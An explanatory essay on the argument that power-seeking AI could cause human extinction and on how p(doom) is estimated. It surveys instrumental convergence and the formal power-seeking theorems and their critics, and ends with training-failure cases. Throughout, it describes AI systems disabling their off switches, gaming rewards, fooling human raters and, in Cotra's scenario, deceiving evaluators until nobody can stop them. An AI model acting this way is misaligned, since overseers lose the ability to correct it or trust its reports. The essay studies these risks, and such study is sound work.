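# Would AI systems kill humans as a means to their goals, and how is the probability of AI-caused doom estimated?

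## What the claim says and what its terms mean

The power-seeking argument is the best-known case that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Its proponents hold that a capable enough AI system would do better at almost any goal if it had more resources and nobody could stop it. People would then die because they stood in its way or depended on things it could use. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated the argument since the late 2000s. Some think building such systems would probably cause human extinction, while others think the argument fails at an early step. Many on both sides estimate the probability of extinction, which people in the field call p(doom).

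The debate reached a much wider public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. On X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend (alignment science), publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. He wrote of the chance that AI will kill all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted by CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

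### What "more than 10%" claims

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock proposed fixing vague forecasts by tying them to something objective and setting a deadline. Hubinger's sentence meets that standard fairly well. The event is the death of all humans, the deadline is in September 2036, and the sentence gives only a minimum probability. Read literally, that probability is also unconditional, so it already accounts for the chance that nobody builds a dangerous system by then.

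The sentence does not specify the cause. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts: people turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or people lose control of it. Hubinger had in mind loss of control, the only one of the two that requires an AI system with goals of its own. In a follow-up that appears in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work, arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon similarly told CNN that current models might do a lot of damage to infrastructure but cannot outsmart humanity, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

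Coxon cited a July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as one reason he spoke out. Security specialists whom Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* saw such break-ins as a faster version of an old computer-security problem. They may well be right about the break-ins, but Hubinger's number could be right or wrong either way, since it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

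Within weeks, retellings got some of these details wrong. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates his "next decade" as "by 2030", which shortens the period by about six years. *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, in the Canadian newspaper L'Express, attributed the 10% estimate to Coxon.

### Goals and what serves them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the most prominent defenders of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, use drivers to illustrate the difference in *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Drivers have different destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel, so you can predict that a driver will stop at a petrol station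 without knowing where they are going.

The standard AI example is a robot whose only final goal is to bring its owner a cup of coffee. Suppose it succeeds 98% of the time if it stays on, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its chance of delivering the coffee is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, if the off switch works, and 98% if it disables the switch. A robot that ranks its options only by the chance of delivering coffee will therefore disable the switch. Nobody gave it the goal of surviving, but it has to stay on to deliver the coffee.

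The example assumes that the robot cares only about coffee. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success by about five percentage points, so if it also valued leaving the switch alone at more than a twentieth of a cup of coffee, it would leave the switch alone. The example therefore shows that survival is useful to the robot, other things being equal. Much of the dispute is about whether survival is also worth what the robot would have to give up for it, judged by the robot's own goals.

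Instrumental convergence is the general thesis that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve most final goals, so many different agents would pursue them. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the philosophical arguments, traces the thesis to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, and lists self-preservation, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources among these goals. Its example is a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money is not part of that goal, but the system could use it to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs. Much of what such agents would pursue is power, in the broad sense of an ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Proponents speak of "most" or "a wide variety" of final goals because there are exceptions. An agent whose goal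 is to do nothing, for example, has little use for money. Later authors have tried to prove versions of the thesis mathematically.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a system clever enough to be dangerous would not necessarily want decent things. His case depends on defining intelligence as skill at "search[ing] for instrumentally optimal plans and policies", because being good at finding ways to reach a goal does not determine what the goal is.

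Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that this sense of "intelligence" is too narrow. In their view, an AI system would threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. A system with that ability would seek rational and ethical coherence instead of keeping whatever goal it started with. Bales and colleagues reply that humans have this richer intelligence, yet some have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. Their reply seems to show that an agent can have the richer intelligence and still threaten humanity, but not how common this would be among machines.

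Orthogonality is only a claim about what kinds of AI systems can exist. It does not predict which goals an AI company's next system will have. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore add a practical claim that systems built with current methods can end up with an enormous variety of final goals, and that researchers find these goals hard to predict or shape. Someone could accept orthogonality but reject the practical claim.

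The practical claim has small-scale precedents. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a task, receives a reward signal, and changes so as to earn more reward. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned a boat-racing video game with in-game points as its reward. It steered in circles to collect points instead of winning the race, because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Another system learned in training to collect virtual apples, avoid monsters, and pick up shields for protection. When it was moved to places without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they were no longer useful. Both systems were misaligned, meaning that their goals conflicted with what their developers or users intended, but neither did any harm.

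Bales and colleagues point out that the argument assumes AI systems that are very good at tasks that help in gaining power, but not ones that are conscious or have humanlike desires. Words like "want" and "goal" therefore don't imply feelings here. The argument does assume that the systems pursue goals in some sense, which some critics dispute. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that developers could and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind.

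In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the claim, "the issue is not malice, but indifference". The superintelligence they imagine cares about various strange things, and keeping humans alive, free and happy is not the best way to get any of them. It would have a reason to remove humanity's ability to interfere, because humans might shut it down, rewrite it, or build a second superintelligence with which it would have to divide the available resources. It would also have a reason to use the material and energy of the planet humans live on. Indifference is still a strong assumption. A system that cared about people even slightly would have some reason to leave them alive, and experts disagree about how much difference a slight reason would make.

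### Words for the outcome

"Doom" covers several outcomes, and speakers rarely specify which they mean. L'Express, citing a 2023 *New York Times* article, traces the term p(doom) to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits Yudkowsky with spreading it. Scribner notes that some people now use the term for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

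Takeover means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. Disempowerment is a broader term for humans permanently losing control over their future, for example through a takeover or by handing over one decision after another until they cannot take them back. Humans may go on living for a very long time afterwards. Mass death could happen without takeover or disempowerment, since a war fought with AI-designed weapons could kill billions while human governments remained in charge on all sides. Extinction means that every human dies. Soares means extinction and calls it the most likely outcome. He told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he was talking about "literally everyone on the planet dying".

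An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as examples. They reserve "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly a tenth or more of the world's population but still allow recovery. The number of deaths alone doesn't determine the category. A plague that killed nine people in ten would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, while a permanent takeover could be one even if nobody died.

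Even the abbreviation "x-risk" has different meanings. Grey and Segerie use it for existential risk in the wide sense, while the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses it only for extinction by AI. Unlike most writers, he states his definition at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026).

### One person, several numbers

Paul Christiano, who formerly led the work on aligning language models at OpenAI, gave a breakdown in 2023 that shows how much the choice of outcome matters. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* presents his figures in full. By "powerful AI", he means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

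| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% additional extinction; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

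The sums are right, but the rows overlap. The 46% includes only 9 of the 20 points for mass death because the other 11 are already counted in the 22% for takeover. The same 9% appears as "most humans die" in the second row and as "extinction" in the third, although these are different events. Christiano gave no separate figure for the death of every human. Since extinction would also kill most humans, his probability for it within those ten years can be at most 20%.

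Christiano could truthfully give different figures for his p(doom), depending on what the questioner meant by doom. He could say 22% for a takeover, 20% for most people dying, 11% for most people dying from a takeover, or 46% for an existential catastrophe. In a podcast interview the same year, quoted by Fortune (2023), he spoke of a 10 to 20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead, and also of something approaching "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Both remarks fit the breakdown, but people who heard only one would get a very different idea of his views depending on which one they heard. He also warned that the numbers were best guesses that changed from day to day and deserved about half a significant figure.

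Christiano also counts his ten years from whenever powerful AI arrives, whereas Hubinger's decade began in September 2026. This makes Christiano's figures for mass death and a ruined future close to conditional risks, which are probabilities of catastrophe given that some event has happened. Comparing the two men's numbers therefore requires an estimate of when such AI is likely to arrive. A person's probability distribution over that date is called their timelines. The date is usually that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work, though each forecaster defines it somewhat differently.

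### The steps from power to a probability

Between a robot that guards its off switch and a 10% chance that everyone dies lie several separate claims:

1. Power is useful for almost any final goal.
2. Some AI system seeks power, and seeks it on a scale that would disempower humanity.
3. It prevails over the people who resist.
4. It kills people, or it spares them.
5. Someone judges how likely all of this is and states a probability.

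Granting one of these does not commit anyone to the next. A student has a use for money and does not rob banks.

Bales and colleagues collect the usual reasons for thinking an AI system might prevail. It could be far more capable than any human at things that bring power, from spreading misinformation to designing weapons. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of these systems could work together. People might also give power away, as when a military hands control of its drones to AI. The paper also offers reasons why anyone would deploy something so dangerous: some people will not believe the warnings, companies and governments will be racing each other, and a system might behave well during development and turn dangerous only once in use.

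The main parties to the dispute disagree about which steps of the argument hold. Yudkowsky and Soares accept every step and expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano takes takeover seriously but doubts that it would kill nearly everyone. Half of his 22% estimate for takeover covers cases in which it does not kill most humans in the first ten years. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also considers takeover a real danger but thinks an AI in control might well leave many people alive. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects a much earlier step. He accepts that power is often useful but denies that this gives good reason to expect AI systems to pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that greater intelligence would bring power that people could not check, and they reject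 the probability estimates as a basis for policy.

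## Whether power is useful for almost any goal

The coffee robot example involves one agent with one goal. To show that power is useful for almost any final goal, researchers need a definition of power that doesn't depend on a particular goal and some way of counting goals, of which there are infinitely many. They have been trying to supply both mathematically since 2015. Critics mostly accept the proofs but dispute what they imply for AI systems that people might actually build.

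### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known proofs. It uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states. Each action takes the agent to another state, and each state has a fixed reward that the agent collects whenever it is there. The full list of rewards, called the reward function, represents the agent's final goal. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. An agent acts optimally if it maximizes its total discounted reward.

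Write V*(s, γ) for the largest discounted total the agent can earn starting from state s, and R(s) for the reward of s itself. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over a range of possible reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can do nothing about that. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, and it puts power on the same scale as a single reward. Roughly, a state gives an agent power to the extent that the agent could do well from there, averaged over the things it might want.

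Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state with no exit, such as being shut down, has a power of 1/2, because the agent collects that one reward forever and the reward averages 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. If it can instead visit the other state but has to come straight back each time, its power is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

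### What "most goals" means

These values depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only goal is to be shut down, shutdown is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by comparing each reward function with its relabelings, which assign the same rewards to the states in every possible order. Going right rather than left "tends to" be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many of its relabelings favour going right as favour going left.

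Suppose an agent can choose one of four outcomes, including shutdown, and will then stay there forever. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and six of those give shutdown the highest reward. An agent with randomly ranked outcomes would therefore prefer shutdown in 1 case out of 4. Any four different numbers would give the same result. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, it would prefer shutdown in 1 case out of 100.

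The general proof swaps rewards between outcomes. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, exchanging shutdown's reward with another outcome's gives a new reward function in which shutdown is no longer best. Among all the ways to assign the same rewards to the outcomes, each one that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with one that favours staying on, and if there are at least two alternatives to shutdown, some that favour staying on are left over. A similar argument covers other choices, provided that the options after one action include a copy of all the options after the other. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, there are positions where going left means immediate death while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will not go left, even though most of these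 reward functions are unrelated to the game's score.

The shutdown result holds for agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. At the opposite extreme, where γ = 0, an agent cares only about the reward of the next state, so it has no general reason to keep later options open.

Turner and colleagues defined power independently of what optimal agents pursue, and the two can differ. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example. In a small environment, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, against 2/3 for the second. This is possible because power is an average over goals, so a state can have high power by being excellent for a minority of them.

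Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They acknowledge that nobody yet understood formally when seeking power, in their sense, disempowers others. Their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated. They expect their main conclusions to generalize, but this is also unproven.

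### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorems but disputes that such counts predict anything. Suppose someone replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states that Thorstad calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can move freely among these states but can never leave, and it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. The argument works if Dreamland is large enough, and nine states are enough in the four-outcome example. There are then 12 outcomes in all, and an agent with randomly ranked preferences ranks a Dreamland state highest in 9 cases out of 12. By the reasoning used to show that most agents would avoid shutdown, most agents would now enter Dreamland and never leave.

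Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove, since developers could tell every AI system about Dreamland and wait for it to go there. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that nine ways of counting sheep are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this answer, but it implies that the number of states behind a door does little to predict whether an agent will go through it. The original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on such a number.

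A defender can reply that the outcomes available to an agent that stays on differ in ways that matter for many goals, while nine kinds of sheep-counting don't. That seems right, but it is a claim about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed not to depend on one.

Thorstad's other main objection is that you can't predict how a given agent will behave from facts about relabeled goals, because the agent pursues its own goal and not a shuffled version of it. The natural way to make the count relevant is to claim that slightly different training could easily have given the agent one of the shuffled versions. Thorstad tests this claim on himself. When he sees an old lady at a crossing, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a man who robs old ladies and hates to help them, but it isn't plausible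 that Thorstad could easily have become that man. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most relabelings would have him commit a crime, but the chance that he actually commits one barely changes.

Turner and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, saying that some relabelings may be more likely than others in practice. How much this weakens their argument depends on how AI systems get their goals, which the theorems can't settle because they don't model training. The count would be a fair guide to systems' behaviour if training gave them goals that were close to random, and Yudkowsky and Soares's view of current methods comes close to that. It would be irrelevant if training reliably produced something near the intended goal. Thorstad leans towards this second view because he thinks a superintelligence could learn enough about morality to see that shutting itself down is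 better than disempowering humanity. But by the orthogonality thesis, a system could learn what people value without coming to value it, so his argument needs more support than he gives it here.

He also thinks that the theorems address the wrong step of the argument. Resistance to shutdown explains why people might fail to stop an AI system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try, let alone why it would want that much power. Turner and colleagues count an agent as seeking power when it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

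### Using up a region the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that deals with resources directly. The model divides the universe into separate regions. The agent holds a pool of resources, and the resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. Its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores each region by the state the region ends up in and follows the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if the region's score is the same whatever happens there.

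The key idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan for a region that may need some resources to get started but eventually returns them and yields new ones. The paper's example is building solar panels, which eventually generate the energy that went into making them. If an agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and the resources from it would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. Leaving the region alone would gain the agent nothing, and it would lose the improvement elsewhere.

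A further theorem extends this to agents that care a little about the region. Δu is the difference between the best and worst scores the agent could give the region. If the extracted resources would raise the total score from the other regions by more than Δu, every optimal plan still extracts them. If the gain would be smaller than Δu, the agent might leave the resources where they are.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world in which each region is a string of m bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about and is indifferent to one region, where we can suppose humans live. If at least m bits elsewhere start as 0, the agent will burn every bit in the human region except perhaps one. To see why, suppose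 it had finished and left two unburned. If a 0 remained elsewhere, it could have burned one of the two and used the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0s remained elsewhere, it must have burned at least one bit in a region it cares about, and it would have done better to burn one from the human region instead.

Even if the agent cares about the human region, it sets the bits there to 1 or burns them for use elsewhere, leaving at most one 0. People who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s there would be very unlikely to get it.

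The paper uses the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In the model, even when resources are plentiful elsewhere, an agent leaves some behind only if taking them would use up more than they are worth. The authors doubt that this would be the case on Earth, where each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. They respond similarly to the claim that AI systems would prefer to trade, since the agent in their model trades for as long as trade brings in more than force would.

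The mathematics is simple, and the authors say that readers who already find the argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems depend heavily on their assumptions. The agent is a perfect maximizer, which makes it close to omniscient. It stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. Other agents, including humans, appear only as part of an environment whose reactions the agent can predict. The bit-counting agent can also nearly always use more energy, whereas an agent that wanted exactly ten 1s would stop once it had them. Finally, the theorems assume a region that offers a "cheap lunch". A theorem about indifference cannot show whether Earth, where people would resist, offers one.

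### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent, Sia, would probably do if she were perfectly rational and her desires were drawn at random from the space of all possible desires. These assumptions concede a great deal to proponents of the view that power is useful for almost any goal.

Gallow's main complaint is that the usual statement of instrumental convergence conflates the claim that power, technology and resources would help Sia if she had them with the claim that it would be rational for her to pursue them. Only the second claim predicts her behaviour, and it doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his projects, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia's only desire is to bring you a quart of milk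 as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first would delay her.

People often answer that a superintelligence like Sia could get resources at very low cost. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls Sia's costs low is assuming something about her desires, even though the same people insist that her desires could be anything. This reply is less convincing when the costs are low because of Sia's abilities. If she could earn a billion dollars in a second, the time would matter to her only if she had some very unusual desires, and a random sample would contain few of those.

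When Gallow works through the decision theory, he finds three biases in what a randomly motivated Sia would choose:

- She leans towards choices that leave less to chance.
- She leans towards keeping her present desires.
- She leans towards choices that give her more choices later on.

Gallow does not find a general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources. The biases he does find are weak. If Sia has n options, the favoured one has more than a 1 in n chance of being chosen, which can still be less than half. The bias towards having more choices later also isn't a bias towards ruling over people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might close off options, because it would leave Sia with fewer agents to interact with.

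The bias towards keeping one's desires agrees with Bostrom's prediction that an agent will resist changes to its goals because a changed agent would no longer work towards the old ones. But there are exceptions. In an example of Gallow's, Sia has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button would make her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right would make her want only to press the left. She has no instrumental reason to guard her present goal, since having it changed is the best way to achieve it.

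*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) makes a more general objection to Bostrom's prediction. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. Before the agent gives up a goal, it can be doing everything the goal requires, and afterwards the goal no longer requires anything of it. So giving up the goal is never an instrumental mistake, and instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

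On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, one reader responded to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* by saying that the dispute seemed to be about the word "goal". The reader argued that the agents worth fearing care about their goals the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Such an agent can foresee that changing its goal would lead to less of what it now cares about. If it chooses actions by their predicted effect on its current goal, it will reject the change, whether or not accepting it would be irrational.

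The paper is about what rationality requires, while the reply is about what such an agent would do, and only the agent's behavior matters for a forecast. The argument also doesn't undermine the point that an agent is usually more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal.

### Random agents and three strengths of convergence

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks that critics such as Gallow and Thorstad have shown that convergence lacks good arguments, but not that it is false. He tries to state the true part of it as generally as possible. He models agents as facing decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. At any point in a tree, each strategy available to an agent gives it a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

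A "random agent" maximizes expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its utilities are assigned at random under three conditions. First, no outcome is favoured in advance, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is. Second, no range of utility assignments is ruled out. Third, the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others, since otherwise it would have no goals.

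Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent must choose between more and less of something. That thing is a weakly convergent goal if the agent is at least as likely to choose more as less, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses more with probability 1. In each case, the condition must hold for every way of generating utilities that meets the three conditions.

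How strongly power converges depends on what "a wider range of lotteries" means:

| What the more powerful position offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and some extra ones (Proposition 1) | Strict |
| An improvement on the other position in every direction (Proposition 2) | Absolute |
| A relabeled copy of the other position's lotteries, and some extra ones (Proposition 3) | Weak only |

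Proposition 1 holds because extra lotteries never make a position worse for an agent. If an agent's favourite lottery is available in both positions, it has no preference between them and chooses at random. But some agents will like one of the extra lotteries best and choose the position that offers it, so that position is chosen more often overall.

In a simple example of Proposition 2, an agent can choose the probabilities of three outcomes, but each must be at least 20%, so its favourite can get at most 60%. If more money or computing power lowers the minimum to 10%, the favourite can get 80%. Every agent gains from this, whichever outcome it prefers, unless it values all three equally.

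Proposition 3 uses relabeling, as Turner and colleagues do, and Tarsney's example shows that extra options can have little value. Going up gives outcome A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries. One swaps the probabilities of A and B, giving A 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6, and the other gives A 1/6, B 2/3 and C 1/6. Going down counts as more powerful because it offers a relabeled copy of the upper lottery plus an extra one. Yet an agent that prefers A to B goes up, an agent that prefers B to A goes down, and the two are equally likely. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

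These results support some of the familiar convergent goals. A dead agent has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. A living agent can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing and can also choose others, so survival gives it more power. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. Resources fit the pattern of Proposition 2 if they help with every goal, which Tarsney admits is an idealization. He also admits that real choices rarely look like this, since nearly every action closes off an option that another would have left open. In Gallow's billionaire example, the money would give the man more options, but the years spent earning it would close off others.

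### Different goals call for different kinds of power

Tarsney proves that no single measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that works for all random agents. Such a measure would help in comparing options that each open some possibilities and close others. In a case with four outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, while another might let it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the other three at 1/6 each.

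An easy-to-please agent, which finds one outcome terrible (utility 0) and the rest excellent (utility 1), prefers the position that lets it rule out an outcome. Its expected utility there is 1, against 5/6 in the position that lets it raise an outcome's probability. A hard-to-please agent, which wants one outcome (utility 1) and finds the rest worthless (utility 0), prefers the second position, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is, and we can't infer that from ignorance about their goals. In cases like this, we can't use convergence to predict what agents will choose without information about how they got their goals.

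The difficulty is smaller when an agent has a chance at absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, it can't do better than that, so easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents both rank absolute power at least as high as anything else. Real agents could never have it, but near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for it and pursuing power is risky and rules out, for example, a quiet private life.

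Even then, agents differ in what they would risk. Suppose that in the four-outcome example an agent can gamble on absolute power, and that failure leaves it with its worst outcome. The hard-to-please agent can get 1/2 without gambling, so it should gamble if its chance of success is above 1/2. If the easy-to-please agent can already rule out the one outcome it dislikes, it has nothing to gain and should never gamble. Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. He doesn't claim to have shown that the chance is that high, since he gives no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

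One agent's power also does not always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking power from the others, but only because they all defer to one another. When agents want different things and won't defer, one of them can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. An AI system with near-absolute power over people who opposed its goals would therefore leave them with almost no power to stop it.

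## Whether an AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity

An agent with a use for power may still have to give up something else it values to get it. Thorstad thinks discussions of instrumental convergence run together three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Goal realization: power and a few similar things would help with a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
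- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Goal realization considers each goal separately, but agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He does pursue money in milder ways, such as hoping for his monthly pay, so goal pursuit is true of him. Catastrophic goal pursuit adds a claim about how far agents will go. Few people go as far as robbing banks, and almost nobody tries to rule the world, partly because most people find the idea unappealing. Someone who claims that AI systems would engage in catastrophic goal pursuit has to show that many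 of them would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve their goals.

Simple systems already show something like goal pursuit. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a standard statement of the case for worry, Joseph Carlsmith describes two teams of AI players that OpenAI trained at hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for hiding or for finding the hiders. The hiders learned to take the ramps that seekers could use to get in and lock those ramps in the hiders' room. Carlsmith also thinks that people's restraint in seeking power depends heavily on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, and a very capable AI might find power about that easy to get.

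Picking up the cheque harms nobody, so the example supports goal pursuit better than it supports catastrophic goal pursuit. In Thorstad's bank example, he refuses to rob the bank even on the assumption that he would succeed. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky writes that people who want money don't start by taking over the world because they can't, and that some wouldn't do it even if they could, because it would feel wrong. He thinks inability would not hold back sufficiently advanced AI systems, and he suspects that developers would find it very hard to train the moral restraint into them reliably.

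### How training could produce dangerous goals

Thorstad calls the usual case for catastrophic goal pursuit the argument from misalignment. Its two premises are that people will soon build and deploy many misaligned AI agents, and that misaligned agents would probably pursue things like power far enough to disempower humanity.

The first premise is easy to accept if any flaw counts as misalignment. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The second premise is plausible only if the flaw is much worse. The system might give far too little weight to avoiding disempowering humanity, or it might give that a lot of weight but value something else that it could get in enormous quantities. Suppose it scores disempowering humanity at minus one million and each new factory at plus one. If ruling the world would let it build two million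 factories, the total score would be plus one million.

Carlsmith explains how training might produce goals like these. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward a proxy, something they can measure that usually goes along with it. In one experiment, people rated whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to appear to hold the object by moving between it and the camera. Such mistakes are easy to fix while people can see what a system is doing. Carlsmith worries that ratings will become a worse guide as systems learn to deceive raters or act in ways raters can't follow.

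Even a perfect measure would not determine what a system ends up wanting. Suppose developers reward a system for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. The system may learn to look for green arrows, and then walk past the exit in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Carlsmith compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people ended up wanting things like sex and status, and they use birth control. In a computer simulation by Ackley and Littman, creatures evolved to hide from predators in trees. They became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them.

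Developers might also fail to notice a bad goal. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company called Magma that trains a system called Alex on a wide variety of difficult tasks, largely by rewarding work that human evaluators like. Whenever the evaluators are wrong, Alex gets more reward for telling them what they believe than for telling them the truth. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have got more reward by not saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. Since Alex understands that it is in training, its best strategy is to look as good as possible and to deceive people when that increases its reward, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". Magma can hire better evaluators and punish any bad behaviour it finds, but Alex could still gain reward by deceiving the better evaluators,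 and the punishments may teach it to delay misbehaving until nobody can stop it.

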